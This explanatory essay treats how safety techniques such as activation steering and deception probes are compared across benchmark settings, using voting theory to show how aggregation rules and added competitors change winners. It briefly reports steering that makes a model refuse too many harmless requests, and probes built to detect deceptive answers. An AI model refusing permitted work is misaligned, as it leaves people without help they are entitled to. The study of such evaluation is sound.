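# When wins across many benchmark settings justify trusting an AI safety technique

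## What it means to say that a safety technique wins across settings

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm. Some techniques change how a model behaves. Others monitor the model while it works, or check its answer before a user sees it. Researchers who propose a new technique usually test it on several models and several kinds of harm, compare its scores with those of older techniques, and report that it does better across these settings. A company that wants to protect its own product then has to decide how much to trust that report, because its product is rarely among the systems tested. That depends on how the researchers combined their separate results and on how closely the product resembles what they tested.

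### Steering, probes and settings

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering these activations while the model runs, with no retraining. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, describe the standard recipe. Researchers collect examples that show a behaviour and examples that lack it, record the activations for both sets, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, $d$. When the model is in use, they add a multiple of that direction to the activations $h$:

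$$h' = h + \lambda d$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. If $d$ points from helping with harmful requests towards safe replies, adding it makes a safe reply more likely. In one of the paper's test cases, a user asks how to steal someone's identity with an email address, a phone number and a name. The unsteered model, Llama-3.1-8B, starts writing a step-by-step guide, but with simple additive steering it declines. Other forms of steering intervene less often. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces activation capping, which pulls activations back only when they drift below the range typical of the model's ordinary assistant persona.

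A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a concept, such as deception, without changing the model's behaviour. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a probe that flags conversations in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations hold, and later turned them into safety monitors.

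How well a probe works can depend heavily on the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect deceptive answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and passed 90% on reasoning versions of those larger models. An accuracy figure for deception probes therefore means little unless the reader knows which models they were tested on.

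A *setting* is one combination of model, modality (text alone, or text with images), concept and dataset in which researchers compare techniques. The *baseline* is the technique that they compare the new one with; it may be a strong rival, or no technique at all. The *effect* is the size of the difference between the two in one setting. A technique wins a setting if it scores better there than the baseline, and its *win rate* is the share of comparisons that it wins. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, writes this arithmetic out for models, and it carries over to techniques unchanged. Let $s_A(d)$ and $s_B(d)$ be the error rates of A and B on dataset $d$, out of $k$ datasets. Then

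$$\delta_d = s_B(d) - s_A(d), \qquad \text{average effect} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_d \delta_d, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{\text{number of } d \text{ with } \delta_d > 0}{k}$$

The average uses the size of each difference and the win rate uses only its sign.

### From a results table to a sentence

In a typical results table, the rows are techniques and the columns are settings. Wang and colleagues tested their own technique, CAM-Steer, which estimates which of seven harms a prompt involves and adjusts the steering to match. They compared it with no steering and with nine other steering methods on three models and seven harm categories, or 21 settings. Each cell gives the percentage of 200 harmful prompts that the model withstood, as judged by another language model. Two of the rows for one model, Qwen3-8B, are shown below as gains in percentage points over no steering. Without steering, Qwen3-8B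 withstood 86.43% of the prompts on average. AdaSteer is a rival method that adapts the strength of the steering to each prompt.

| | Hate | Drugs | Financial | Privacy | Self-harm | Sexual | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer | +4.0 | +5.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 | +3.5 | −1.0 | +8.0 | +4.3 |
| CAM-Steer | +16.0 | +5.0 | +6.5 | +14.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +5.5 | +7.4 |

According to the abstract, CAM-Steer "outperforms the evaluated baselines in average defense success rate" across three models and seven harm categories. The full table supports this, but a higher average doesn't mean that CAM-Steer wins in every setting. It beats no steering in 20 of the 21 settings and loses the other by one prompt out of 200. Compared with all the baselines, it has the highest score outright in only 10 settings. On Qwen3-8B, it loses to AdaSteer in four of the seven categories but still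 has an average three points higher, because it loses those four by only one to five prompts each and leads by 24 prompts on hate and 23 on privacy.

Comparing techniques across many settings requires an *aggregation rule*, which turns the separate results into one score or ranking. Voting theory studies the same problem, with ballots in place of settings. Two such rules are averaging and counting wins, and whether CAM-Steer beats AdaSteer on the rows above depends on which rule is used.

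Many papers use looser wording. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls the benefit of its steering method "consistent across model families and benchmarks". The evidence is six comparisons (three models on two benchmarks), each between a steered model and its unsteered version. The steered model had a lower rate of unsafe output in all six. *SAVeS* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, describes steering as "effective across model families", meaning that it can substantially change safety behaviour. It also finds that the gains depend on the model and that steering can make a model warn of dangers that are not there. Some claims are wider still. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the method in a *Science* paper can find and steer more than 500 concepts.

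Readers tend to infer more from a claim that a technique wins across settings than the arithmetic supports. Oh found that the share of papers claiming "state of the art" in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Researchers usually check only whether the average is better, but Oh argues that readers may also take the phrase to mean that the improvement is meaningfully large, the wins are consistent, and the ranking would survive small changes to the test.

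### Five claims

"It wins across settings" can mean at least five different things. To distinguish them, let $y_i$ be the measured effect in setting $i$, and $\theta_i$ the true effect there, which is what we would measure with unlimited test prompts. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the true effects over a population of similar settings, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ the true effect in the next setting, and $c$ the size of loss that a deployer would call serious.

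| | Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It won in these settings | $y_i > 0$ in most of them |
| 2 | It is better on average over these settings | $(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k)/k > 0$ |
| 3 | It is better on average over settings like them | $\mu > 0$ |
| 4 | It will probably be better in the next setting | $P(\theta_{\text{new}} > 0)$ is high |
| 5 | It will not do serious harm in the next setting | $P(\theta_{\text{new}} < -c)$ is very low |

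Each claim generally needs more evidence than the one above it, but a claim does not always imply the ones above it. For example, a technique that has no effect will do no harm in the next setting, but it will not improve results there.

A count of wins records observed results, and chance can change it considerably. Wang and colleagues rebuilt CAM-Steer's directions from other random draws of examples. On Qwen3-8B, one of these reruns beat AdaSteer's published scores in six of seven categories, while the main run won three. The average share of prompts withstood rose only from 93.79% to 94.36%. A claim about the true average over the tested settings still has to allow for this noise, but the average is much steadier than the count of wins.

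Generalizing from the tested settings to similar ones adds a second source of uncertainty, the choice of what to test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error margins, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider set. The same reasoning applies to whole settings.

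Somebody also has to judge what counts as "like them". Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that medical statisticians combining clinical trials treat the effects as *exchangeable*, meaning that the effects may differ but nothing known in advance indicates which will be larger. If people know of something that matters, such as a difference in the patients, the assumption fails unless the analysis accounts for it. In AI research, such differences are often obvious. All three models in the CAM-Steer experiments have open weights and 8 to 9 billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. They also tried the technique on seven harm categories for which they had built no steering directions. The gain on Qwen3-8B was 1.5 points, compared with 7.4 on the original seven, although the unsteered model already withstood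 94% of the new prompts and so had less room to improve.

Even an average over similar settings does not settle what will happen in the next one. If a technique gains 50 points in one setting out of ten and loses 1 point in each of the others, its average effect is +4.1, but it will probably make the next setting slightly worse. If the signs are reversed, the average is −4.1, but the technique will probably help. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this by comparing eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which show no detectable variation in the true effect, with 80 artificial trials whose results scatter widely in both directions. The standard analysis gives the same average and margin of error for both sets, although a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them. The sets differ in *heterogeneity*, the variation of the true effect from setting to setting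 beyond measurement noise, whose standard deviation is written $\tau$. When $\tau$ is large, a *confidence interval* for the average effect $\mu$ can still be narrow if there are enough settings, but a *prediction interval*, the range for the effect in one new setting drawn from the same population, will be wide. Medical statisticians can also estimate the chance that a treatment will work in a future setting, which *Random effects meta‐analysis* lists among the aims of such an analysis.

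The risk of serious harm is even harder to judge, because it concerns rare bad outcomes, and a table with a few columns may contain none. AlphaSteer, another rival method in the CAM-Steer experiments, raised the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B withstood by 3.3 points. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, it left the same model 14 points worse off than no steering. AdaSteer gained 4.3 points on the harmful prompts but lost 8.1 on the jailbreaks. Nobody could have predicted those losses from the results on harmful prompts. A technique can also do harm that the measured effect doesn't include. Simple additive steering raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B withstood by 14.7 points, but the model's score on a test of 200 harmless requests fell from 94.5% to 85.0% because it refused too many of them.

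A deployer with one product needs the last two claims to hold for that product: that the technique will probably be better there, and that it is very unlikely to do serious harm. Oh describes someone who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its average over 57 subjects and ends up with one that is weak at chemistry. A developer that ships one technique to thousands of customers, however, or a regulator that recommends a default, may reasonably care most about the mean over settings like those tested, since gains in one place offset losses in another. Higgins and colleagues accept that health care providers may also care most about the mean, but hold that a prediction for a new study is potentially the most relevant result. Still, the customer who bears a loss doesn't benefit from gains elsewhere, and with a safety technique that loss may be the harm the technique was meant to prevent.

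### A constructed example

The numbers in the following table are invented so that every method of combining results can be applied to the same data, and the example is small enough to check by hand. Technique A is new, and the baseline is the technique that a deployer already uses. L1 to L8 are language-model settings, and V1 and V2 are vision-language settings, in which the model takes images as well as text. The effect, in percentage points, is how many more harmful outputs per hundred prompts A prevents than the baseline does. A negative number means that A prevents fewer. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in each measurement.

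| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | L7 | L8 | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of A over the baseline | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | −2 | −6 |
| Standard error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A wins eight of the ten settings, and its average gain is 4 points.

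## What voting theory proves about combining rankings

In the constructed example, counting wins and averaging both rank technique A above the baseline. But most published tables compare more than two techniques, and with three or more, counting wins can give contradictory results. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785. It is now part of social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this theory to machine learning benchmarks by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. For safety techniques, each setting is a voter, each technique is a candidate, and a setting's ballot ranks the techniques from best score to worst.

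Zhang and Hardt call an aggregation rule ordinal if it uses only these ballots, and cardinal if it uses the scores. A win rate is ordinal, and an average score is cardinal.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors studied voting methods one at a time. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that any acceptable method should meet and asked which methods meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five such conditions, restated here in benchmark terms.

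| Condition | What it requires of a rule for ranking techniques |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of ballots, however much the settings disagree. |
| Ordering | The rule always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If A beats B in every setting, A ranks above B overall. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no single setting whose winner in each pair always ranks higher overall, whatever happens elsewhere. |
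| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how A and B compare in each setting. |

Each condition looks mild. Arrow proved that with three or more techniques, no ordinal rule meets all five.

To see why they clash, take three settings with these results:

| Setting | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

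A beats B in two of the three settings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. A rule that follows the majority on every pair would put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. So any rule that always produces a ranking must fail to follow the majority on at least one pair. Suppose the rule puts A level with or above C, although A beats C only in setting 1. By independence, it must do the same in every table where A beats C in setting 1 and loses to C in the other two.

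Now suppose the order in setting 1 is A, C, B, and C comes first in settings 2 and 3. C beats B everywhere, so the rule must rank C above B. It also puts A at least level with C, so A ranks above B. This argument doesn't depend on how settings 2 and 3 order A and B, so setting 1 alone puts A above B, even if B beats A in both of the others. Similar steps show that setting 1 decides every other pair too, which makes it a dictator. With more than three settings, the same reasoning applied to groups of settings shrinks the deciding group until only one setting is left.

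In practice, the condition that gives way is usually independence. A win rate handles any table, always yields a ranking, respects unanimous results and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. So must the Borda count, which gives each technique points for its place on each ballot. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out that it produces the same ranking as the average win rate. Suppose there are four techniques and three settings, with four points for first place and one for last. The order is A, B, C, D in one setting and B, A, C, D in the other two, so B leads A by 11 points to 10. Researchers then improve C and D in the first setting until both overtake B there. B drops to 9 points and A takes the lead, although A and B compare exactly as before in all three settings. (The numbers are the encyclopedia's, with settings in place of its voters.)

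Arrow's version of independence keeps the list of candidates fixed and varies the ballots, as in this example. Zhang and Hardt's version also covers changes to the list, so the order of two models must not depend on which other models are included. A win rate violates both versions, which people have often confused.

### Nine tasks and a fourth model

Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem with three models and nine tasks, and then add a fourth model.

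| Tasks | Order of the three models | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

They define the win rate of model $i$ as

$$\bar w_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $w_{ij}$ is the share of tasks on which model $i$ beats model $j$. The sum includes a comparison of each model with itself, which never counts as a win, so with three models and nine tasks the denominator is 27. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, which makes 10/27. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, which also makes 10/27. Model 3 has 7/27.

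When model 4 joins, the first three models keep their order on every task. But model 2 beats the newcomer on all nine tasks, and model 1 beats it on only six. Model 2 now has 19/36 and model 1 has 16/36, so the tie is gone. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but a recount gives 16/36. The conclusion is the same.)

The newcomer finishes directly behind model 2 on every task, as a slightly worse copy of model 2 would. A slightly worse copy of model 1 would have the opposite effect and put model 1 ahead by 19/36 to 13/36. Adding weaker variants of a safety technique to a paper's results table could therefore raise the technique's win rate relative to its rivals, even if the variants were included only to show which of its parts matter. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) raises a similar concern about chatbot leaderboards that rely on users' votes.

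Comparing the models in pairs avoids this problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a method that counts, for each pair, the tasks on which one model does at least as well as the other, and decides the result by majority. Adding a fourth model can't change the result between models 1 and 2. Here, though, the results form a majority cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. Model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. Whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on most tasks, and each developer could truthfully claim that its model beats a leading rival on most of the benchmark.

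How often cycles occur depends on how much structure the results have. With three settings and three techniques, there are 216 possible sets of ballots without ties, and 12 of them, about 6%, contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with random ballots, the chance of a cycle somewhere in the table approaches certainty as the number of candidates grows. Real ballots are not random, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

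Some theorists would rather give up independence. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that Arrow's version is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably modified one. Gerry Mackie, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that the condition excludes information about candidates who clearly matter, such as Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election. The ranks of other techniques can also help compare techniques A and B. If five others finish between A and B in one setting and none do in another, A's lead is probably larger in the first. But that inference depends on which techniques the researchers happened to include, and scores, when available, show the gap directly.

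Another option is to accept a partial ranking. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compare algorithms for training neural networks by several criteria at once. On a given test problem, they count one algorithm as better only if it is better by at least one criterion and worse by none. If the criteria conflict, the two algorithms are incomparable. Applying the same rule to settings instead of criteria makes A and the baseline in the constructed example incomparable, because each wins in some setting. CAM-Steer and no steering are also incomparable in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because CAM-Steer narrowly loses in one setting. The rule never ranks one technique above another that beats it in some setting, but it will rarely rank two techniques at all when the table is large and noisy.

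### Two techniques and unequal settings

Arrow's theorem says that no ordinal rule works for every table, but a rule can still work for some tables. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two techniques. For that case, a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports counting wins. It shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The rule must handle any pattern of wins and losses. It must treat all settings equally (anonymity), so that only the number of wins matters. It must treat both techniques equally (neutrality), so that reversing every result reverses the verdict. Finally, it must respond to improvement, so that if A gains a win, the verdict can't move towards B and a tie becomes a victory for A. In the constructed example, majority rule chooses A by eight settings to two.

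Anonymity is a questionable requirement when evaluating safety, because it counts two settings equally even if failures in one lead to rude replies and failures in the other help someone build a weapon. The encyclopedia reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that when voters have different amounts at stake, majority rule no longer produces the greatest total benefit, but a weighted majority does if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. In the constructed example, the baseline wins the weighted vote if each vision-language setting counts more than four times as much as a language setting. If the stake in each setting is the size of the effect there, A wins by 48 to 8, and a vote weighted this way always agrees with the average.

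Neutrality is also open to doubt. A deployer knows how the current technique behaves in its product, and a replacement may fail in ways no one has seen. The deployer could reasonably keep the current technique unless the new one wins by a wide margin. A's eight wins out of ten would meet a three-quarters threshold but not a nine-tenths one.

Condorcet also argued for majorities by treating votes as evidence. Suppose each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about some fact, independently of the others. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If nine settings each have a 70% chance of favouring the better technique, most of them will favour it about 90% of the time. But if the nine settings are three models tested on three datasets each, and each model's three results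 always match, the figure drops to 78%, the same as for three settings. The argument also assumes that the same technique is better in every setting. If A is better for text and the baseline is better for images, as the constructed results suggest, the size of the majority only reflects how many settings of each kind the researchers chose.

Another objection is that Arrow's theorem requires too much of a rule for combining experimental results. Arrow wanted a rule that could handle any ballots because voters may have any preferences. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that moral criteria are different, since a criterion can rank the same alternatives in only one way. Someone with a finished results table could say the same about settings, and for a one-off decision the objection seems right. It is weaker for a leaderboard that will receive new entries, or for a research field that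 wants one rule for many papers, because people have to choose those rules before they know the results.

### When scores can be averaged

Arrow's theorem does not rule out averaging scores, because an average uses more information than ranked ballots contain. But Amartya Sen extended the theorem in 1970 to rules that use scores, and the extra information helps only if scores from different voters are comparable in some respect.

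Suppose that the scores in each setting are meaningful only up to a choice of scale, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Anyone may then replace a score $s$ in setting $i$ with

$$s' = a_i s + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

and may choose different values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ for different settings. Because the new scores carry the same information as the old ones, a rule should give the same ranking for both. Sen proved that with three or more candidates, no rule with this property meets Arrow's other conditions. An average doesn't have the property, because its ranking can change with the scales.

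For example, two techniques, X and Y, might be compared in two settings. The first measures the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses. In the second, a judge rates the safety of the model's replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe).

| | Prompts refused (%) | Safety rating (1 to 5) | Average of the raw numbers | Average with the rating rescaled to 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 2 | 46 | 57.5 |
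| Y | 80 | 4 | 42 | 77.5 |

X wins on the raw numbers because a difference of ten percentage points outweighs a difference of two rating points. After rescaling, Y wins by 20 points, even though the replies are the same.

Zhang and Hardt warn that one task with a wide range of scores can dominate an average and come close to being a dictator. They add that a shared scale may not be enough, since gains can be easier on one task than on another. Researchers sometimes rescale each setting by the spread of scores among the techniques they tested. This makes the settings roughly comparable, but the spread depends on which techniques were tested, so adding a technique can again change the order of two existing ones.

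The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that any of three kinds of comparability is enough to avoid the impossibility result. If a gain of one point means the same in every setting, it makes sense to add or average the scores. If levels are comparable, so that a technique can be called safer in one setting than in another, a rule can rank techniques by their worst setting. If each setting has a meaningful zero, such as a minimum acceptable level of safety, a rule can count the settings in which a technique falls below it. The encyclopedia's version of this last rule breaks ties by the ranking of one voter chosen in advance.

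The effects in the constructed example are all measured in harmful outputs prevented per hundred prompts, so averaging them is legitimate if a harmful output does about equal damage in every setting. A then wins by 4 points. A deployer who regards the baseline's current performance as the minimum acceptable would instead count two failures for A and none for the baseline. Under that standard, a new technique can at best tie with the baseline, so the standard makes sense only if any decline from the baseline is unacceptable.

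Another option is to have a judge grade each technique in each setting as good, acceptable or dangerous, then rank the techniques by their median grade. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but the grades must mean the same thing in every setting. If judges may apply very different thresholds, the grades contain no more information than the ballots, and a similar impossibility result applies. The median is also an odd choice for safety, since a technique that is good in six settings and dangerous in five has a median grade of good.

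### Results that fit on a line

Arrow's proof needs ballots that conflict in particular ways. If the results never conflict like that, majority rule can meet all the other conditions. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found the best-known case, in which ballots are *single-peaked*. This means the candidates can be arranged along one line so that, on every ballot, candidates rank lower the further they are from the favourite in either direction.

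An output filter might have lenient, medium and strict versions. A test of how much harmful text gets through might rank them strict, medium, lenient. A test of how many harmless answers the filter blocks might give the reverse order, and a test that combines the two might put medium first. Treated as ballots, these rankings disagree about which version is best, but none puts medium last.

Single-peaked ballots cannot produce a cycle. Suppose lenient beat medium, medium beat strict, and strict beat lenient, each in most settings. Any two majorities share at least one setting, so in some setting strict beats lenient and lenient beats medium. Medium would come last there, which single-peaked ballots rule out. A cycle in the other direction fails for the same reason. In Zhang and Hardt's nine tasks, each of the three models comes last on at least two tasks, so no ordering of the models on a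 line makes the rankings single-peaked. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the ballots in Condorcet's original example, which produce a cycle, cannot be single-peaked either.

Black's result assumes an odd number of voters. With an even number, ties can prevent a consistent ranking even if the ballots are single-peaked. Ten settings are therefore slightly more awkward than nine or eleven, although adding a ballot chosen in advance solves the problem.

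In Wang and colleagues' steering experiments on Qwen3-8B, the rankings of three methods happen to be single-peaked. CAM-Steer never comes last of the three in any of the seven harm categories, so it can be placed in the middle of the line, between AdaSteer and no steering. The pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, with AdaSteer first, CAM-Steer second and no steering last, although CAM-Steer has the highest average. Single-peaked ballots guarantee that majority rule gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking may still be the wrong one to act on if the sizes of the wins matter.

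Gordienko and colleagues looked for such structure in results from HELM, a public evaluation suite, for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They treated metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as voters, with a separate set of ballots for each subject. In the formal logic subject, GPT-4 is the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 is the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gives the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. These rankings form a cycle in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

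The researchers found cycles among accuracy and efficiency metrics in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they ranked models by average place, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude-3-Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until Llama-2 was added. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude-3-Opus down one place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was.

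These searches show that the problems can arise in most subjects, but they don't show that most comparisons are affected. To see how common the helpful structure is, the researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 combinations. In 1,426 of them (41%), the ballots were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Across all combinations and subjects, the majorities formed a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random ballots.

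Most of the agreement comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. The four accuracy metrics differ mainly in how strictly an answer must match the expected text. With accuracy metrics alone, ballots were single-peaked in every subject in 99% of combinations, compared with 33% when the set included speed or length of output. For sets of one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of subjects had single-peaked ballots, although majorities still formed a ranking in 81%. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine-learning repository, only four met any of the three conditions that the researchers proved sufficient for a consistent majority ranking, but 40 had such a ranking.

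This escape works for safety techniques only if they differ mainly along one dimension, such as how readily they intervene, and every setting's ranking is single-peaked along that dimension. That is plausible for several versions of one filter or for one steering method at different strengths. It is much less plausible for a table that mixes steering, probes and output filters, because each may fail for its own reasons, as Boxo and colleagues' deception probes did on small models. If steering comes last in some settings, probes in others and filters in the rest, the rankings are not single-peaked. The ranking in the deployer's own product would also have to fit the pattern, and the tested settings can't guarantee that.

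Measurement noise makes the condition harder to check. Two techniques with nearly equal scores can finish in either order by chance, which may create a cycle or hide one. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the exam questions in cases where the original majorities formed a ranking. On average, the top model still beat every other model in 87% of the new samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

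If none of their conditions holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking directly whether the majorities form a ranking, and then whether one model beats all the others. If neither is true, they take the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from that group based on the application's priorities. On OpenML, this gave a shorter list for 18 of the 19 datasets that needed it. It doesn't help with Zhang and Hardt's nine tasks, where the group contains all three models. Adding model 4 expands the group to all four, even though model 4 loses to model 2 on every task.

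## How the winner changes with the aggregation rule and the competitors

With three or more techniques, every rule for combining rankings has some defect, so researchers who publish a results table have to choose which defect to accept. This choice can change which technique wins even when nobody disputes the scores, but readers rarely notice it because most papers report a single total.

### Seven rules

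| Rule | How it ranks techniques | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | By the average score over all settings | Large gains, even if they come from a few settings |
| Mean win rate | By the average share of rivals beaten in each setting | Finishing high among whichever rivals are in the table |
| Kemeny | By the full ranking that agrees with the most head-to-head results, counting every pair in every setting | Agreement with the results as a whole |
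| Copeland | By the number of rivals a technique beats in most settings, minus the number that beat it in most | Beating many rivals, however narrowly |
| Bradley-Terry | By a strength for each technique, fitted to predict the head-to-head results | Winning often, with allowance for the strength of the rivals faced |
| Maximin | By the worst defeat that any single rival inflicts, smallest first | Having no rival that wins by a wide margin |
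| Fewest last places | By the number of settings in which a technique comes last, with ties broken by the bottom two places, then three, and so on | Rarely being the worst choice |

All the rules except the mean score use only which technique beat which. The mean win rate appears below as the Borda count, which ranks the techniques in the same order. "Maximin" can also mean ranking techniques by their worst setting, but in the table above it means ranking them by how they do against the rival they do worst against.

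The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor $i$ a strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank recommendation algorithms, treating each dataset as a match between every pair. The model is best known from LMArena, a website where users vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. It is useful there because some pairs of chatbots are compared far more often than others. In a complete results table, where every technique is compared with every other in every setting, the model gives the same order as the win rate and the Borda count. *Leaderboard Hacking* traces several weaknesses of chatbot leaderboards to the model's link with the Borda count.

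Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, in which the majorities form a cycle, shows how far these rules can disagree. It contains only rankings, so it has no mean score.

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 and 2 tie |
| Bradley-Terry (relative strength) | 11 | 11 | 7 | 1 and 2 tie |
| Copeland (rivals beaten minus rivals lost to) | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three tie |
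| Kemeny (results, out of 27, that fit the best ranking with this model first) | 17 | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Maximin (tasks lost to the toughest rival) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Fewest last places | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Models 1 and 2 each rank alone at the top under some reasonable rule, but model 3 at best ends up in a three-way tie. The Bradley-Terry strengths also misdescribe the results, because a single strength per model cannot represent a cycle. They imply that model 1 beats model 3 on 61% of tasks, but it loses on five of the nine.

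Adding model 4, the slightly worse copy of model 2, puts model 2 ahead under Borda and Bradley-Terry. Under Copeland, models 1 and 2 still tie, but model 3 falls behind. Model 1 stays first under Kemeny and maximin. Counting last places still ranks model 2 first, but it ranks model 4 second, ahead of model 1, even though model 1 beats model 4 on six of the nine tasks. Adding a different model could change the maximin ranking too. For example, a model that beat model 1 on seven tasks and model 2 on only four would put model 2 ahead of model 1.

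### New competitors on real leaderboards

*Leaderboard Hacking* measures this effect using more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. For each model, the researchers looked for the competitor whose duplication would help it most, and added up to ten copies of that competitor with the same record of wins and losses. Most models gained between one and seven places, and the biggest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. These gains came from deliberate manipulation, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard should usually matter less. The winner can change too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case in which changing the set of alternatives changes which one has the highest Borda count.

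Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, added competitors at random instead. Using published results from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tasks, they started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the ranking of the first two. Over 50 runs on GLUE, which had 30 systems, the ranking changed about eight times per run under Borda, about three times under Copeland and maximin, and never under the mean score. Copeland and maximin were steadier than Borda but less decisive, since maximin left 21 of the GLUE systems tied and Copeland left six.

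The same researchers compared the winners under eight procedures, including Borda, Copeland, maximin and fewest last places. They left out Kemeny because finding its winner takes too much computation in general. The number of possible orders rises from six for three techniques to 3.6 million for ten. On GLUE, two of the eight procedures gave a different winner from the mean score. On SuperGLUE, seven did, counting ties and one procedure that found no winner.

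Much of the disagreement concerned the human volunteers whose scores appear on both leaderboards. On GLUE, many AI systems had higher mean scores than the humans. Two procedures that give extra weight to first places moved the humans up 13 places to second, because the humans were still the best at several tasks. On SuperGLUE, three procedures ranked the humans first. Researchers were using these leaderboards to argue that AI had surpassed people at understanding language, and that conclusion depended partly on averaging the scores.

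Changing the task weights gives even more freedom. For 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found weights under which no other system beats it head to head. T5, for example, is unbeaten if two of the tasks count equally and the rest count for nothing. A developer that chooses the weights after seeing the results therefore has a good chance of finding some that favour its own system.

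### Rules for someone who fears the worst

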